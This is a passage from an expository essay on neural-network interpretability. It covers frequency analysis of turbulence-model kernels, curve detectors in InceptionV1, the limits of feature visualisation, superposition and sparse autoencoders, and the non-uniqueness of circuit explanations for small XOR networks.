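The first kernel keeps slow variation and removes the fastest, so it is a low-pass filter. The second does the opposite, so it is a high-pass filter. Any signal on a grid is a sum of waves, so a kernel's response at each frequency determines what it does to any signal. *Consistent and scalable detection and comparison of spatial patterns* (2026) explains that when the grid wraps around at the edges, the eigenvalues of a kernel's convolution matrix are the Fourier coefficients of the kernel padded with zeros.

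Subel and his co-authors padded each 5×5 kernel to 128×128 and took its Fourier transform. They report that they gained no physical understanding from looking at the 25 weights directly. Since 4,096 spectra are too many to inspect, they used k-means clustering, which groups similar spectra and represents each group by its average. The averages for layers 2 and 10 included low-pass, high-pass, band-pass and Gabor filters. Band-pass filters keep a middle range of frequencies, and Gabor filters pick out stripes of a certain width and direction within a small area.

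These names are accurate for many single kernels, but they rule out very little. A 5×5 kernel has only 25 weights, so its spectrum can't change sharply with frequency and tends to have a few broad peaks. The kernel looks like a low-pass filter if the highest peak is at zero frequency, a high-pass filter if it is at the highest frequencies, and a band-pass or Gabor filter if it is anywhere between. Some kernels with random weights would fit these names too. Clustering the kernels of an untrained network in the same way would show how much of the pattern comes from training.

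A later study, *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models* (Darman, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the kinds of filter in a network reveal little about its task. The researchers trained nine-layer networks on four simulated ocean flows, two dominated by roughly round eddies and two by long jets. They found low-pass, Gabor and high-pass filters in the second layer for every flow, and they acknowledge that this does not distinguish one physical system from another.

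### What retraining on a new flow changed

Subel and colleagues wanted networks trained on one flow to work on another. They used transfer learning, which keeps most of a trained network fixed and continues training one or a few layers on a small amount of new data. The original training used 2,000 samples, and the retraining used 200. For each of three changes of flow, they retrained every hidden layer on its own, every pair of layers and every set of three.

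| Change of flow | Best layers to retrain | Worst single layer |
|---|---|---|
| From decaying turbulence to continuously forced turbulence | 2 and 5 | 10 |
| Reynolds number raised from 1,000 to 100,000, which adds small eddies | 2 | 7 |
| Forcing moved from wavenumber 25 to 4 (fewer, longer waves across the grid) | 2 | 10 |

Retraining this network worked best near the input, although the usual advice, which comes mostly from work on classifying photographs, is to retrain the layers nearest the output. When the flow changed from decaying to forced, the simulation was as poor with layer 10 retrained as with the original network.

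Only a few kernels changed much in retraining, and Subel and his co-authors examined the four that changed most for each change of flow. In layer 2, eleven of the twelve kernels examined went from relatively inactive to clear low-pass filters. In layer 10, inactive or irregular kernels became other irregular kernels, some recognisable as band-pass or high-pass filters. The corrections for the old and new flows differed at large scales, so the researchers concluded that retraining layer 10 failed because that layer could not learn the low-pass filters it needed.

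They also showed that a new low-pass kernel in layer 2 changed the spectrum of its channel only at wavenumbers up to about 20. A low-pass kernel can hardly do anything else before ReLU, so this confirms the calculation more than the explanation. The result for the third change of flow is harder to reconcile with their account. Π had changed at large scales and not noticeably at small ones, yet retraining layer 10 still closed the gap in the simulation and did only slightly worse than retraining layer 2. Layer 10 did do worse on a separate measure, the correlation between predicted and true values of Π.

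Layer 2 may also have adapted better simply because it was easier to train. When the researchers perturbed its weights in random directions, the error on the new flow varied smoothly and stayed much lower than when they perturbed deep layers. To test the filter explanation more directly, an engineer could copy only the few new low-pass kernels into the original network. If those kernels explain the improvement, the modified network should show most of it.

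Darman and colleagues retrained only layer 2 of their ocean network and saw a similar shift towards large scales. Many kernels' strongest response moved to a lower wavenumber, and where it didn't move, it generally grew. Before retraining, activations on the new flows were too weak from the early layers onward, and the stronger kernels helped correct this. Darman and colleagues counted only each kernel's highest peak, although some kernels have several. They say more work is needed to explain how the kernels process information at different scales.

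### Why the names of the kernels do not name the network

If the network consisted only of kernels, their names would combine easily. Applying (−1, 2, −1)/4 and then (1, 2, 1)/4 multiplies each wave by both responses:

(1 − cos ω)/2 × (1 + cos ω)/2 = (sin² ω)/4

This is a band-pass filter that peaks at π/2. It completely removes the alternating signal +1, −1, +1, −1, because the second kernel's response is zero at that signal's frequency, π.

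Putting a ReLU between the two kernels changes the result. The high-pass kernel passes the alternating signal unchanged, and ReLU turns it into 1, 0, 1, 0. This is the sum of a constant 1/2 and an alternating signal of height 1/2. The low-pass kernel removes the alternating part and keeps the constant, so the output is 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, whereas multiplying the two kernels' frequency responses gives zero.

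ReLU can also create higher frequencies. It turns the repeating signal 1, 0, −1, 0 into 1, 0, 0, 0, which contains a constant, the original frequency and the alternating signal 1, −1, 1, −1, which has twice the original frequency. This also happens in networks whose layers learn frequency multipliers directly and discard everything above a cut-off. *Learning the solution operator of standing waves with a Fourier neural operator* (2026) points out that the nonlinear steps in such a network can produce frequencies above the cut-off.

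Subel and colleagues give an exact formula for this effect. ReLU multiplies the signal by a mask that is 1 where the signal is positive and 0 elsewhere. In Fourier space, this multiplication mixes frequencies. The mask depends on the input. In the example it is 1, 0, 1, 0, but if a bias adds 1 to the alternating signal before ReLU, the values become 2, 0, 2, 0 and ReLU changes nothing. So no fixed frequency response can describe a kernel and ReLU together.

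Subel and his co-authors compared spectra before and after ReLU and found that ReLU played a significant part in the changes from retraining only when the flow went from decaying to forced. The one kernel of the twelve in layer 2 that did not become a clear low-pass filter belongs to this case. It affected the sign of the values in its channel, and therefore which of them ReLU set to zero, which a list of the frequencies it passes would not show.

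Each hidden channel is also a sum of 64 filtered channels, plus a bias. Suppose two channels carry the same signal, and the layer applies (1, 2, 1)/4 to one and (−1, 2, −1)/4 to the other. The kernels sum to (0, 1, 0), so the low-pass and high-pass filters together leave the signal unchanged. If the second kernel has the opposite sign, (1, −2, 1)/4, the sum is (1/2, 0, 1/2), with response cos ω, which removes the signal 1, 0, −1, 0. Both versions of the second kernel are called high-pass and have the same magnitude at every frequency, so the clusters and peak locations, which describe magnitude, don't distinguish them.

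Researchers can include these effects by measuring responses in the running network. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) describes feeding random noise into a trained network and recording the output spectra of selected kernels. The paper notes that the earlier layers have already transformed the noise, so the spectra don't describe the kernels alone. The spectra also describe the network's behaviour on noise, and the network may set different values to zero when given a real recording.

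Spectral readings can be much more conclusive when the correct frequency multipliers are known in advance. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) compares the multipliers learned by networks that imitate physics simulators with multipliers derived from the equations. The comparison supports a proof of when such a network becomes more accurate than the simulator it learned from. The analysis covers only one class of equations, on grids that wrap around. No comparable list of correct multipliers exists for the turbulence network's 36,864 hidden kernels.

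### The same kind of layer as wavelet shrinkage

Researchers who study image-denoising networks have also described convolutions and ReLU in terms of wavelet shrinkage, an older method of removing noise. Wavelet shrinkage splits an image into slowly varying and rapidly varying parts. In the rapidly varying parts, edges tend to produce a few large values and noise produces many small ones. The method sets values smaller in magnitude than a threshold t to zero, moves the others towards zero by t, and then recombines the parts into an image.

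Two ReLUs are enough for the middle step:

S(z) = ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(−z − t)

With t = 1, this turns 3 into 2, −3 into −2 and 0.5 into 0. In a network, the biases can supply the threshold. *Soft Autoencoder and Its Wavelet Adaptation Interpretation* (2018) builds this thresholding into a network and gives conditions under which the network performs wavelet shrinkage exactly. Other designers fix the wavelets before training.

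The match with frequency filters is less certain for ordinary networks. Zavala-Mondragón, de With and van der Sommen (2023), in *A signal processing interpretation of noise-reduction convolutional neural networks*, show that the same equations also resemble low-rank approximation, which keeps only the strongest patterns in an image. They warn against taking the analysis as "a literal description of what trained models do".

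Low-pass and high-pass kernels are consistent with both frequency filtering and wavelet shrinkage, because a wavelet transform is made of such filters. The two descriptions differ in what the biases and ReLUs do. One way to tell which fits is to keep the frequency fixed and change the strength of the signal. The table compares how an alternating signal changes under a linear filter that halves it and under a soft threshold at t = 1.

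| Height of the alternating signal | Height after the linear filter | Height after the soft threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |

A test at height 2 alone would not distinguish them. Proportional output does not prove that a filter is linear either, because a ReLU network without biases also doubles its output when its input doubles. A linear filter's output for two signals added together must also equal the sum of its outputs for each.

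Changing the biases also tests the threshold account. Zavala-Mondragón and his co-authors trained a small network to remove noise from pictures of random triangles, then set its biases to zero. Part of the noise came back in a test photograph, as expected if the biases had been suppressing it. They suggest that linear filtering may have removed the rest. In a further experiment, they scaled the biases with the estimated noise level, and the network performed better on noise stronger than any in its training data, which also fits the threshold account. But a version trained without biases improved too, so thresholds cannot be the only mechanism available to such networks.

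Zavala-Mondragón and colleagues also checked whether the network's filters could take an image apart and put it back together without loss, as those of a wavelet transform can. The trained filters approximately passed this check when matching filters in the two halves of the network started training with identical weights, but those in the deepest layers failed it when matching filters started with different weights. The wavelet description therefore fitted the first network much better than the second, even though both produced nearly identical pictures from the same noisy photograph. They regard the experiment as a proof of concept, since the results changed drastically with the learning rate and starting weights.

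Neither linear filtering nor wavelet shrinkage can fully describe what the turbulence network does. If every eddy spins the other way, the vorticity and the stream function both change sign, but Π stays the same because it depends on products of the two. A linear filter's output would change sign, and so would the output of wavelet shrinkage, because S(−z) = −S(z). A network that predicts Π accurately for both flows must therefore do something that neither description includes.

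## Curve detectors in an image classifier

"Low-pass" and "Gabor" describe what a kernel does to waves. Researchers can also name a unit after the pictures that make it respond. From 2018, Chris Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI did this for InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014 that sorts photographs into categories. Their best-studied case is ten units, each a channel in an early layer called mixed3b. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls them curve detectors. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation.

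The training labels named animals and objects, never curves. The researchers chose curve detectors partly to persuade sceptics. Most people in the field accept that networks contain edge detectors, many doubt reports of units for ears or faces, and curves lie somewhere in between. A sceptic can always say that a unit responds to something that merely accompanies curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, therefore split the name into four claims:

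1. Curves themselves cause the response.
2. The unit responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
3. It has no important second function.
4. Together the units cover every orientation.

### What makes the units respond

The researchers started with feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a chosen unit's activation. For the curve units this produced curves every time, even when the researchers also optimised for varied pictures. Olah and his co-authors regard this as causal evidence, because the method adds only what raises the activation. The pictures also contained short lines at right angles to the curve and contrasting colours on its two sides, which the name "curve detector" doesn't cover. Nobody knows why the short lines are there. One suggestion is that many curved objects in photographs have them, such as wheels with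 spokes and clock faces with marks around the rim.

A picture made this way shows what activates a unit most, but the unit might also respond more weakly to other things. To find out, Cammarata and colleagues recorded how one of the ten units, 3b:379, responded to photographs from ImageNet. It was active in 11% of cases. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. The images that activated the unit strongly were reliably curves. But most of the images that activated it did so weakly, and many of those had no curve that Cammarata could see.

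The researchers argue that a strong activation should count for more than a weak one because it has more influence on later layers. When they weighted images by activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. A unit can reach that share even if most of the images that activate it contain no clear curve. Suppose that, of 1,000 image patches, 10 contain a clear curve and give an activation of 120 each, 100 others give 10 each, and the remaining 890 give zero. Only one in eleven of the patches that activate the unit has a clear curve, yet those patches contribute 1,200 of the total activation of 2,200, or about 55%.

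Cammarata and colleagues attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images. They multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight, which gives that input's exact contribution to the unit's value before ReLU. When they turned these contributions into pictures, they saw faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none. They suggest that 3b:379 is better than people at finding curves in such cases. This may be true, but it makes the name hard to refute, because it treats disagreements between the unit and the labeller as the labeller's mistakes. A fairer check would mix these pictures with ones from unrelated units and ask people who don't know the hypothesis to find the curves.

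Drawings allow better control than photographs, so the researchers drew curves of varying orientation and radius. The best ones raised a unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp angles produced a weaker response, mainly when one arm lined up with part of the preferred curve, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner. In a separate test they rotated photographs, and as one unit's activation fell, the unit for the next orientation became more active.

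These results make "curve detector" a better-supported name than those given to the turbulence kernels, because it predicts both what should excite the unit and what should not. The name is still only a rough description, since it predicts fairly well which pictures will excite the unit but not how strongly. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve moved the activation by several standard deviations, which the researchers describe as fragility.

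### Reading the curve from the weights

The weight on channel 117 in the first section could not be interpreted because channel 117 had no name. Olah and his co-authors worked forward from the pixels, naming the units in one layer so that they could interpret the weights in the next. The layer before mixed3b contains simpler curve detectors, and a 5×5 set of weights connects each of these to each full curve detector in mixed3b. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by zeros and small negative weights. When they have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The researchers interpret these weights as an algorithm that checks each point along the expected curve for a small piece of curve running in the right direction.

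A simplified curve detector takes input from three positions, at each of which the previous layer detects rising, flat and falling lines. The unit adds 1 for a rising line on the left, 1 for a flat line in the middle and 1 for a falling line on the right. It subtracts 1 for a falling line on the left or a rising line on the right. It then subtracts 1 from the total and applies ReLU.

| Picture | Left | Middle | Right | Sum | Output |
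|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Pointed roof | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Flat line | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rising line | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bowl | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The unit responds most strongly to the arch and less strongly to the pointed roof, much as the real units respond more to curves than to angles. Someone who knows what the earlier detectors respond to can predict this from the weights without showing the unit any pictures.

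The reading of the real weights involves two simplifications. Two convolutions with a ReLU between them connect the layers, and Olah and his co-authors acknowledge that they multiplied the convolutions together as if the ReLU were absent. A ReLU between two kernels can change the result completely, as it did for the alternating signal in the turbulence section. The researchers also left out many smaller weights whose role they do not understand.

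Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) also checked the algorithm by building it. In *Curve Circuits*, they set the weights of an artificial version by hand, using what they had learned about how the network makes curves from edges and lines. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but its explanation is much shorter than one might expect because many of the units are rotated copies of one another. When the researchers tested both versions on drawn curves of many radii and orientations, the artificial units approximated the natural ones. However, the artificial units coped less well with changes in colour and texture, which the name "curve detector" implies they should handle.

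The rebuilt curve detectors are better evidence than the replica of DEERNet, because the researchers found the whole algorithm in the trained weights before they rebuilt it. According to *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, they also put the artificial units into InceptionV1 and mostly recovered its original performance, which is a stricter kind of test than the DEERNet replica provided. The artificial units may still be missing something, since the recovery was incomplete and the network might tolerate some errors in ten units among thousands.

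### How far to trust the pictures

Much of this argument involves feature visualisation. The researchers used it to name the earlier units, and those names made the later weights readable. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether the pictures it produces necessarily show what a unit does in normal use, and found that they could make the pictures show almost anything.

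Their first method adds a few units to InceptionV1. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. A new unit E outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for the kind of synthetic image that appears during feature visualisation. Another new unit, A, copies F when E is 1 and copies D when E is 0. With a large constant, such as 100, two ReLUs can do the switching:

A = ReLU(D − 100E) + ReLU(F − 100(1 − E))

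The activations below are invented.

| Input | D | F | E | First term | Second term | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic doughnut | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

On photographs, A is a feather detector. Feature visualisation starts from noise, so the classifier E outputs 0 throughout, and increasing A means increasing D, which produces a picture of a doughnut. Geirhos and his co-authors modified every unit in the last layer this way, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. The small loss came from errors by E, which correctly told photographs from visualisation images 99.49% of the time. The researchers could also make the visualisations show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a hand-made filter.

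Their second method needs no classifier because feature visualisation usually drives activations far above anything a photograph produces. The researchers added a term with a bias so negative that the term stayed at zero for every natural image and became positive only at these extreme values. In one layer of a ResNet-50 network, this made the visualisations of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

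Nobody had tampered with the InceptionV1 that Olah and his colleagues studied, so these experiments show only what could go wrong. Geirhos and his co-authors therefore also tested unmodified networks. If a synthetic cat shows what a cat unit responds to, it should activate much the same units on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. They took the similarity in processing between two photographs of the same class as the highest they could expect, and used photographs of different classes for comparison. The networks processed synthetic images along largely different paths from natural ones, and the researchers conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

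That conclusion seems too broad for the curve detectors. The check uses pictures made for whole classes, such as cats, while a curve unit lies only a few layers from the pixels. Geirhos and colleagues also prove that feature visualisation can be guaranteed reliable only for someone who already knows a lot about the network. The researchers had such knowledge of the curve units because they could follow the weights back to the pixels. But the argument does weaken some of the other evidence. Drawn curves, like feature visualisations, are not photographs, and an activation 24 standard deviations above average is well outside the normal range. The hand-labelled photographs and the weights are safer evidence.

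In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had already compared a feature visualisation to a variable name in a program. It is easier to remember than a number, but they do not intend it to capture everything the unit does. They also used photographs to check for weaker responses that the pictures would miss. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a way to find hypotheses, but it is less reassuring when researchers use the names to interpret the next layer's weights, because a wrong name makes the interpretation wrong too. Geirhos and colleagues accept that feature visualisations are useful and want more reliable ones.

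Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how much such pictures help people. Participants saw synthetic images or photographs that strongly activate a channel, then predicted which of two new images would activate it more. With synthetic images, they were right 82% (± 4) of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs, they were significantly more accurate, as well as faster and more confident. The advantage held across most layers and for both experts and lay people. When participants saw only one example, their accuracy fell to 65% with synthetic images and was again higher with photographs.

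So the pictures do carry information, but photographs carry more and take no effort to make. In later experiments on how well people can predict units' responses, Zimmermann and his colleagues found that neither larger models nor better image classifiers were easier to interpret.

A good score in such an experiment does not prove that a name is right. Many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly are of clocks. A participant who took it for a clock detector would probably predict its strongest responses well and still be wrong about what it computes. Testing the unit on a drawn arc or examining its weights would reveal the mistake, but the participant sees only strongly activating photographs.

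### Units with more than one meaning

Curve detectors are unusually easy to interpret. Olah and his co-authors describe a unit in a later layer that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation showed no sign of a shared feature, such as shininess or symmetry, that would explain all three. Polysemantic units like this one make weights ambiguous. If two connected units each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can read or adjust any of them separately.

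Two adjacent layers of InceptionV1 show how such units can arise. The first has a fairly pure car detector, which combines wheels at the bottom with windows at the top. The second spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect parts of dogs, rather than keeping it in one unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it lets a network represent more features than it has units.

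For example, two units can carry three features. Suppose a dog's head facing left gives activations of (1, 0), a dog's head facing right gives (0, 1), and a car gives (1, 1). If a and b are the two activations, the next layer can recover all three:

- car = ReLU(a + b − 1)
- left-facing dog = ReLU(a − b)
- right-facing dog = ReLU(b − a)

The car gives 1, 0, 0 on these three formulas, and each dog gives 1 only on its own formula. This works as long as the features do not occur together. A left-facing and a right-facing dog in the same place would also give (1, 1), so the next layer would compute 1 for the car and 0 for each dog. Neither unit has a single name, because the first responds to left-facing dogs and cars and the second to right-facing dogs and cars. Layers with hundreds of units have room for many more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially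 with the number of units.

Some units have several reasonable names for a different reason. Unit 4a:406, in the layer after mixed3b, looks like a curve detector with odd extra responses at two other angles. Photographs suggest that it detects the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, which would explain the extra responses. Cammarata and colleagues prefer the second description but say such cases involve judgement. The name can also depend on the method used to choose it. Net Dissect, which labels units by the visual concepts they correlate with, associates one unit in mixed3b with cats, while Olah and his co-authors think it detects whiskers pointing left. In the layer before mixed3b, they also describe "triangle detectors" that later layers seem to use mostly to detect several edges at once. A name based on what activates a unit can therefore differ from one based on how the network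 uses it.

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* sorts the first 1,056 units into families, such as curves, colour contrasts and textures. It warns that many of these families are only convenient groupings and that some units were studied for only a few minutes. In mixed3b, the last of the five layers it covers, some units are too complex for a simple geometric description but not yet specific enough to name after an object. Some seem to be early steps toward detecting an animal's body part, but they still respond to much else.

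In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. If that means 80% of the first 1,056 units, they understood about 845 of those and only about a quarter of the rest. The estimate is the team's own and doesn't cover the weights between units, which Olah presents as the next step. He also said that no human being understood any non-trivial neural network. The remaining units might take a lot of work, as the curve detectors did. The researchers expected to spend a week on that family and spent months, although they say the basics were clear at first glance.

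### The missing curve detectors

Olah ended the talk with open questions, including whether networks contain features that nobody sees because each is only a small part of many units. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found some among the curve detectors, the family that researchers had studied most closely. The original study had reported two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations covered by the ten curve units, and suggested that units responding to two different curves helped to fill them.

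Gorton used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions. If x is the list of activations at one position in an image, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a constant list, each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that direction in x. There are more directions than units, up to eight times as many in Gorton's experiments, but a penalty on the total strength keeps most strengths at zero for any one input. A direction can involve many units, so it can represent a feature that no single unit shows. Gorton trained these autoencoders on 5 billion activations from InceptionV1's first five main layers.

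In mixed3b, some of the learned directions closely matched known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at orientations that no unit responded to. Gorton tested them with the same kind of drawn curves the original researchers had used, so the results are directly comparable. The method also separated some mixed units. A unit in the second layer that Olah and his co-authors could not categorise split into directions for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and edges. A detector of boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

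One unit responds to two very different curves. The autoencoder split it mainly into three directions, one for each curve and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty. As the penalty increased, the double-curve direction grew weaker and the two single-curve directions grew stronger. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also means the list of features depends on a setting the experimenter chooses, like the smoothness criterion for DEERNet.

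In the example with dogs and cars, the activations (1, 1) could represent one car or two dogs facing opposite ways. Gorton's penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its direction, so the total is √2, or about 1.41, for a car and 2 for two dogs. The autoencoder would therefore use the car. With the three formulas given earlier, the next layer also detects a car, so this describes the network correctly even if the photograph shows two dogs. But the description would be wrong if the next layer used the first unit alone as a sign of a left-facing dog. The autoencoder can't distinguish these cases because it learns only from the activations of one layer, not from the weights that follow.

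Gorton calls the paper a very early report and does not try to show that the examples are typical. The training favoured strong activations to save computing time, so the directions may describe weak ones less well. Weak activations were the part of 3b:379's behaviour that the name "curve detector" explained worst. Still, the result changes the earlier account, in which ten units seemed to be the complete family. Even the researchers who had spent months on those units could not find the rest by examining one unit at a time.

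### Circuits in vision models since 2025

Most of the unnamed units in InceptionV1 are in its later layers. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) applied a variant of Gorton's method to five of these layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. Each consists of parallel branches with kernels of different sizes, and earlier work had found that similar features in the early layers tend to occur in the same branch. Bozoukov gives examples of this grouping in each of these five layers. The examples help show where features of a certain kind are and suggest that the later layers are organised like the early ones, but they don't show how many features have names.

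A complete list of a network's features would not explain its weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025) argues that a network does more than store features in superposition, because it must also calculate with them using a limited number of units and weights. Without a theory of such calculations, according to the paper, circuits can look hopelessly mixed together. Olah and his colleagues could interpret the curve circuit because most of the earlier units feeding into it already had names. In a layer where one weight serves several features, a researcher who knows every feature may still be unable to tell which calculation that weight belongs to.

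Other researchers look for circuits automatically instead of naming units one at a time. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes a method for AlexNet, an older image classifier. For each of AlexNet's 1,000 categories, the method ranks every connection by its contribution to that category's output and removes the lowest-ranked ones. The researchers then measure how well the reduced network reproduces the original output. In the median case, 5% of the connections were enough to reach 85% of the full network's score.

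This narrows the search a great deal but leaves the circuit's operations unnamed. AlexNet has about 60 million weights, so 5% of its connections is still around 3 million, about 60 times as many as in the curve circuit. The 85% threshold is also a choice, and the removed connections may matter for unusual photographs.

ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain's Visual Neurons Actually Work* reports that a team from Carnegie Mellon and Princeton began with a network of 60 million parameters that predicts how neurons in the visual system respond to images. The team trained smaller networks to imitate it and removed redundant filters, ending with about 10,000 parameters for each neuron, a fifth of the number in the curve circuit. The calculation in a model of that size is much easier for people to follow. But as with the two networks for absolute value, matching outputs do not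 show that an explanation of the small model is also true of the large one.

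## A network small enough to list every explanation

XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There is more than one way to build it from simpler logical operations. The not-both formula, (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), requires at least one input to be 1, but not both. The two-case formula, (A AND NOT B) OR (NOT A AND B), combines the two cases in which only one input is 1.

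| A | B | A OR B | NOT (A AND B) | A AND NOT B | NOT A AND B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network trained on XOR could use either formula, or something else, and give the same answers. Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual tests of an explanation can identify which one it uses. Their main example has only two hidden layers of three units each. Its 18 connections can be kept or dropped in at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways, few enough for a computer to go through them all. The curve circuit, with about 50,000 parameters, is far too large to check every alternative.

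For a network built by hand, the question is easy. The not-both formula needs two ReLU units:

h₁ = ReLU(A + B), h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂

Here h₁ is above zero when A OR B is true, and h₂ is 1 when A AND B is true. The two-case formula becomes ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A), with one unit for each case. Training rarely produces weights as tidy as these, so researchers rely on tests.

### Two ways to search

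One strategy is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers when everything else is removed, and then interpret it. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers. A circuit that gets one of the four XOR inputs wrong has an error of 0.25, and a perfect circuit has an error of zero.

To interpret a circuit, researchers assign a logic gate to each unit and choose which of its activations count as 0 and which as 1. This mapping is consistent if translating a unit's activation to 0 or 1 gives the same result as applying its gate to the translated activations of the units before it. In the hand-built network, the input (1, 1) makes h₂ equal to 1, which translates to 1, and 1 AND 1 is also 1. Labeling h₂ "AND" is consistent if the two results match for all four inputs.

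The other strategy is to propose a formula and then look for it in the network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that a search of this kind can't find an algorithm that nobody specified in advance. The test is an interchange intervention, which has three steps:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the activation of the unit under test.
2. Run it on another input, the base, but replace that unit's activation with the recorded one.
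3. Make the same replacement in the formula and compare the outputs.

To test the hypothesis that h₁ represents A OR B in the hand-built network, let the base be (0, 0) and the source (1, 1). In the formula, A OR B changes to 1 while A AND B keeps its base value of 0, so the output is 1 AND NOT 0, which is 1. In the network, h₁ changes to 2 and h₂ stays at 0, so the output is 2. The two agree if outputs above 0.5 count as 1. XOR is 0 for both the base and the source, so the network could not have matched the formula by repeating its normal output for either input.

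The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source input pairs on which the network and the formula agree. Four inputs make 16 pairs, and for h₁ they agree on all 16. If we instead hypothesize that h₁ represents A AND NOT B, from the two-case formula, they agree on only 10. Neither hidden unit can represent A AND NOT B, because both have the same activation for (1, 0) as for (0, 1). Interventions therefore settle which formula is right for this network.

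### The counts

In the trained network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. They also tested two candidate formulas by interchange interventions and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, "minimal" meaning that mappings contained in a larger one are not counted. Both formulas mapped perfectly onto the network, in more than one place.

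The 85 circuits have an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Adding the 159 mappings gives 45,702 explanations, most of which Méloux and his co-authors consider incompatible with one another.

They repeated the search on many networks, varying the width of the two hidden layers from two units to five.

| Units in each hidden layer | Median number of circuit interpretations | Median number of perfect minimal mappings |
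|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

These counts leave out networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The interpretation counts are too low because the researchers skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network and did not consider gates spread over several units. But the 159 mappings in the main example are unusually many. Networks in a later comparison of training with and without noise averaged about 10 each.

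When Méloux and his co-authors trained networks of width three to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as they added gates, up to four, and then showed no further significant change. They had expected a network with more tasks to use its units more efficiently. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400.

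*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 follow-up, looks for the conditions under which small Boolean networks have a unique circuit. Larger hidden layers again led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on the size of the weights, correlated only weakly with uniqueness. Networks trained on simpler tasks had one causal pathway but more redundant circuits. If a single pathway can contain many circuits, counting circuits is a poor way to estimate the number of mechanisms.

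### Whether the explanations disagree

In an appendix, Méloux and colleagues describe another XOR network, which has 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. They list all 24 interpretations of one of these circuits, so readers can see how the interpretations differ.

In half of them, a certain unit in the first hidden layer is labeled NAND, meaning NOT (A AND B), and in the other half it is labeled NOR, meaning NOT (A OR B). The label depends on which threshold separates 0 from 1. The two thresholds below come from the appendix, and the activations are invented to fit them.

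| Input | Activation | Threshold −0.003 | Threshold 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Name of the unit | | NAND | NOR |

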